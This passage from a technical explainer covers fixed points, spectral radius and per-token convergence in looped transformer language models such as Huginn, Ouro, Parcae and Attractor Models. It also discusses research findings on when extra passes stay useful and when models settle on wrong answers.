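| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 4 | No | Drifts |

Researchers made Retrofitted Llama by converting an ordinary language model into a looped one. Ouro repeats all 24 of its layers, so it has no separate opening or closing layers.

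The distance to pass 128 is zero at pass 128 whether or not a model has converged, so the evidence for convergence is how early that distance becomes small. It became small quickly in three of the models, but Ouro's state kept moving, even though its steps from one pass to the next also became small. A search that accepts a state because the next step is short can therefore accept one that has not converged. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

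When the whole block reaches a fixed point, the output of each layer inside it also settles at its own fixed value. Suppose a block has two layers, and the first halves the state while the second adds e. With e = 1, the state settles at 1 after the first layer and 2 after the second. Recording the state after every layer therefore shows a constant cycle between 1 and 2, even though the state at the end of each pass stays at 2. Blayney and colleagues call these cyclic fixed points, and plots of Retrofitted Llama's states show such a loop. The loop is not a limit cycle of the pass-to-pass rule, because that rule leaves the state unchanged.

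The attention patterns settle too. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern can change between passes by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Over eight passes, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other passes. This held even for Ouro, although its patterns drifted later.

To describe what the layers do within a pass, the researchers measured how widely each token spreads its attention. The score is 0 if each token attends to only one token and 1 if each attends equally to all the tokens available to it. They compared how this score changes through one pass with how it changes through the layers of an ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The resemblance is unsurprising for Retrofitted Llama, which started from an ordinary model's weights, but Parcae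 developed the pattern without that starting point. Each pass through these two models thus repeats much of the sequence of work that an ordinary model does once.

Geiping and colleagues found that the states of some tokens in Huginn do not settle. Some kept orbiting, including the state of the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, and others moved steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Blayney and colleagues classified all the tokens in the GSM8K test set and found that about 0.02% behaved in these ways, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots. These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye, but the behaviour was rare at every setting they tried.

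Blayney and colleagues also ran 12-layer models with random weights. Most designs with input injection reached a fixed point, but none of those without it did. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with injection.

### What the spectral radius controls

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, separate the update into a linear part and everything else:

s(i) = A s(i−1) + B e + N(s(i−1), e)

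A is the matrix that multiplies the old state, B e is the injected input, and N is the nonlinear contribution of attention and the feedforward networks. Without N, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1. If the model just adds its input to the old state, or has no injection, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius is exactly 1.

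Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in retrofitted OLMo-2. But the equation holds only for Parcae and the retrofitted models, because Huginn and Ouro also normalise the state itself. Huginn's 0.24 therefore does not show that it meets the condition.

Even where the equation holds, the condition is weaker than a stability test at a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues call it necessary for convergence, but that is true only of the system without N, because the full Jacobian includes the derivative of N. If A is 0.5 and N adds 0.8 times the state near the fixed point, a small displacement grows by a factor of 1.3 at each pass. If A is 1 and N subtracts half the state, the displacement halves at each pass.

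A spectral radius below 1 helps keep the state from growing without limit. In Parcae and the retrofitted models, attention and the feedforward networks receive normalised inputs, so N can add only a limited amount at each pass. A radius below 1 shrinks what earlier passes added, while at 1 the additions can accumulate. A bounded state can still oscillate, so showing that it settles requires running the loop or computing the full Jacobian.

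Prairie and colleagues found that failed training runs had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. They designed Parcae so that A is diagonal, with diagonal entries between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the unconstrained design did so only at the lowest.

Blayney and colleagues then varied only this property by training versions of a 140-million-weight Parcae with A replaced by a single number, from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 passes. When they ran the A = 1 version for longer, its state kept growing, its predictions got worse and its attention patterns drifted. The A = 0.25 version kept nearly the same attention patterns and predicted text about as well through 128 passes. Because the versions differed only in how they carried the state forward, comparing them gives much better evidence that stability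 keeps extra passes usable than comparing Huginn with Ouro does.

### When tokens settle

Fixed points also explain when more computation stops helping. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured how much a small looped model's predictions changed from one pass to the next. The model was trained with an average of eight passes. The median token settled by pass six, and 10% of tokens were still changing at pass eight and 0.1% at pass 16. Spaces settled earliest and content words latest. The average prediction error stopped falling at about eight passes and stayed the same up to 32.

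Logan then froze each token once its prediction had almost stopped changing. This matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94 passes, while a simple classifier trained to predict when to stop needed 7.99. The saving is only in the number of passes, because Logan's software still computed the frozen tokens. The results come from one training run.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in Huginn. The paper counts a token as settled once each further pass changes its state by less than 2%. Tokens settled after different numbers of passes, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The rank correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14, so the tokens in a long text don't simply settle from left to right.

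They also tested whether the final state could replace the path that led to it. A looped model normally stores a separate set of attention keys and values for every pass. The researchers kept only the set from the last pass and had later tokens use it in every pass. The models had always been trained with five passes. Discarding the earlier sets raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21% in models whose training traced errors back through all five passes, but by at most 3% when training traced them back through only the last two. When the models ran for 64 passes, the increases were over 25% and at most 2%, respectively. The training method can therefore determine whether a loop develops usable fixed points, even when the number of passes is the same.

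### What keeps extra passes usable

Ouro normalises its state at the end of every pass, which might be why it can run for more passes than in training. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*. They tested a larger Ouro, with 2.6 billion weights, on evaluating logical circuits whose answer was one of two tokens. Its accuracy was 64.2% at the four passes used in training and fell slowly to 58.3% at 32. When they removed the normalisation between passes, accuracy was zero from the fourth pass onward, because the model no longer output either answer.

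The state's length never exceeded 2.021 times its value after one pass, so the state had not exploded. Viakhirev and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on two tasks, with 16 runs per task with the normalisation and 16 without it. The models without it were never worse, and did better when the number of passes differed from training. They conclude that the loop in use has to match the loop in training. Removing a part from a trained network can therefore show that this network depends on the part, but not that the task requires it.

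However, the small models with normalisation ran the same loop in training and testing and still lost accuracy at numbers of passes other than the one they were trained on, so a matching loop is not enough to prevent this loss. These results are compatible with the experiment on Parcae, since a state can become unlike those seen in training without growing. They also show that a model without a fixed point can degrade slowly, as Ouro did.

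A fixed point affects behaviour only if the model gets near it in normal use. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model with 27 layers that runs each layer twice before moving to the next. An analyst could repeat one layer a hundred times and find where its output settles, but Loopie stops after two. For such a model, studying the direct effect of the second application is better than studying the attractor.

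### Training a model to converge

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, make the fixed point part of the design. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller network T then refines it, and a solver looks for the vector y\* that satisfies

y\* = T(y\*, y₀)

The solver combines several recent estimates of y\* to get there faster than plain repetition would. It stops when another pass would change the vector by less than a set fraction of its length, or after a maximum number of steps.

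Training such a model doesn't require storing every pass, because the equation for the fixed point determines its derivative. In the earlier example, s\* = 0.5s\* + e, so increasing e by 1 raises s\* by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With many dimensions, the Jacobian J replaces 0.5, and the calculation uses the inverse of I − J. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad usually leave out this inverse, which would give 1 instead of 2 in the example. In a test with 60 million weights, this shortcut raised perplexity only from 33.91 to 34.05 and cut peak memory by almost a factor of five.

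Injection mattered in the same small model. When T received y₀ at every step, 99.7% of tokens converged within the limit, compared with 12.4% when y₀ was only the starting point. Perplexity rose from 34.05 to 51.92 without injection. A deep equilibrium model of the same size, which starts from zero and solves for a hidden state instead of an output vector, had a perplexity of 42.18 and needed an average of 14.6 steps, compared with 8.4 for the small model.

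Larger Attractor Models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same size. At 770 million weights, the Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for the transformer and 12.49 for Parcae. The paper's claim that this model beats a 1.3-billion-weight transformer is true on two of its four measures. The larger transformer had a slightly lower perplexity, 11.95, on held-out text from the training source.

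Training also made the loop almost unnecessary. The first network learned to propose vectors so close to the fixed point that the models performed about as well with one step of the loop, or none, as with many. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. This effect limits what a fixed-point analysis can explain, because the first network, an ordinary transformer, does most of the computation before the loop begins. An analyst would have to study that network to learn how the model reaches the attractor.

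### Settled answers can be wrong

A model can settle on a wrong answer, so convergence is a sign of correctness only if training makes it one. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of whether the size of the last change to the model's state could separate right from wrong solutions to hard Sudoku puzzles. With conventional training it did no better than chance, because the model also settled on wrong solutions and became more confident in them. With the paper's own training method, it separated them almost perfectly.

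Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, distinguish several ways a looped network can fail on Sudoku puzzles and mazes. It may have no attractor that gives the right answer, it may have both right and wrong ones, or the right one may have a small basin. They ran networks from 512 random starting states on each of 256 Sudoku puzzles and found examples of all three. Restarting from other states can help if a correct attractor exists, but without one, no amount of computation will help.

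Huang, Geng and Kolter enlarged the correct basins by training from random starting states and adding a little noise at each step. With the same amount of computation, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes, but only from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku. Running the Sudoku network four times longer gave 93.0%, and combining 128 such runs gave 99.8%. Choosing the run that had settled most completely worked well after this training, but a majority vote could do better on networks trained without it.

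This analysis can identify a wrong answer as an attractor and measure how easily the network falls into it, but it doesn't explain why the weights created an attractor with those particular mistakes. Sorting attractors into right and wrong would also be much harder for a language model than for a puzzle solver, because a puzzle has a single checkable solution, while text can continue in many acceptable ways.

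It is also unclear what a settled state means. Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick answers to science questions from Huginn's states. Accuracy rose for about ten passes and then levelled off, so the early passes make useful information easier to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched Huginn's states during arithmetic for a structured sequence of intermediate steps like written reasoning and found little evidence of one, though their decoding methods could have missed steps in another form. A stronger test would be to change a suspected intermediate result between passes and check whether the final answer changes accordingly.

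### A new fixed point for every token

All of these fixed points are for a single, unchanged text. When the model adds a token to the text, the opening layers produce a new vector and the loop starts again. In the one-number example, changing the input from 1 to 3 moves the fixed point from 2 to 6. A model that writes 500 tokens therefore solves 500 different fixed-point problems.

The attractors also play a different role from those in the one-unit memory, where which attractor the state settles into records the past. Huginn's loop usually reaches the same result from any random start, so its starting state carries no lasting memory. The memory is in the text and the stored keys and values, as in an ordinary transformer. When Geiping and colleagues started each loop from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, the loop needed one or two fewer passes, as expected if successive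 tokens often have nearby fixed points.

A fixed-point analysis of a looped model describes how the model selects one token. It can show that a small disturbance during the loop disappears before the model selects a token, but not whether an agent that selects a different token will return to its original plan. To find out, an analyst could change one token, let the model continue writing, and compare the later text and actions with those of an undisturbed run.
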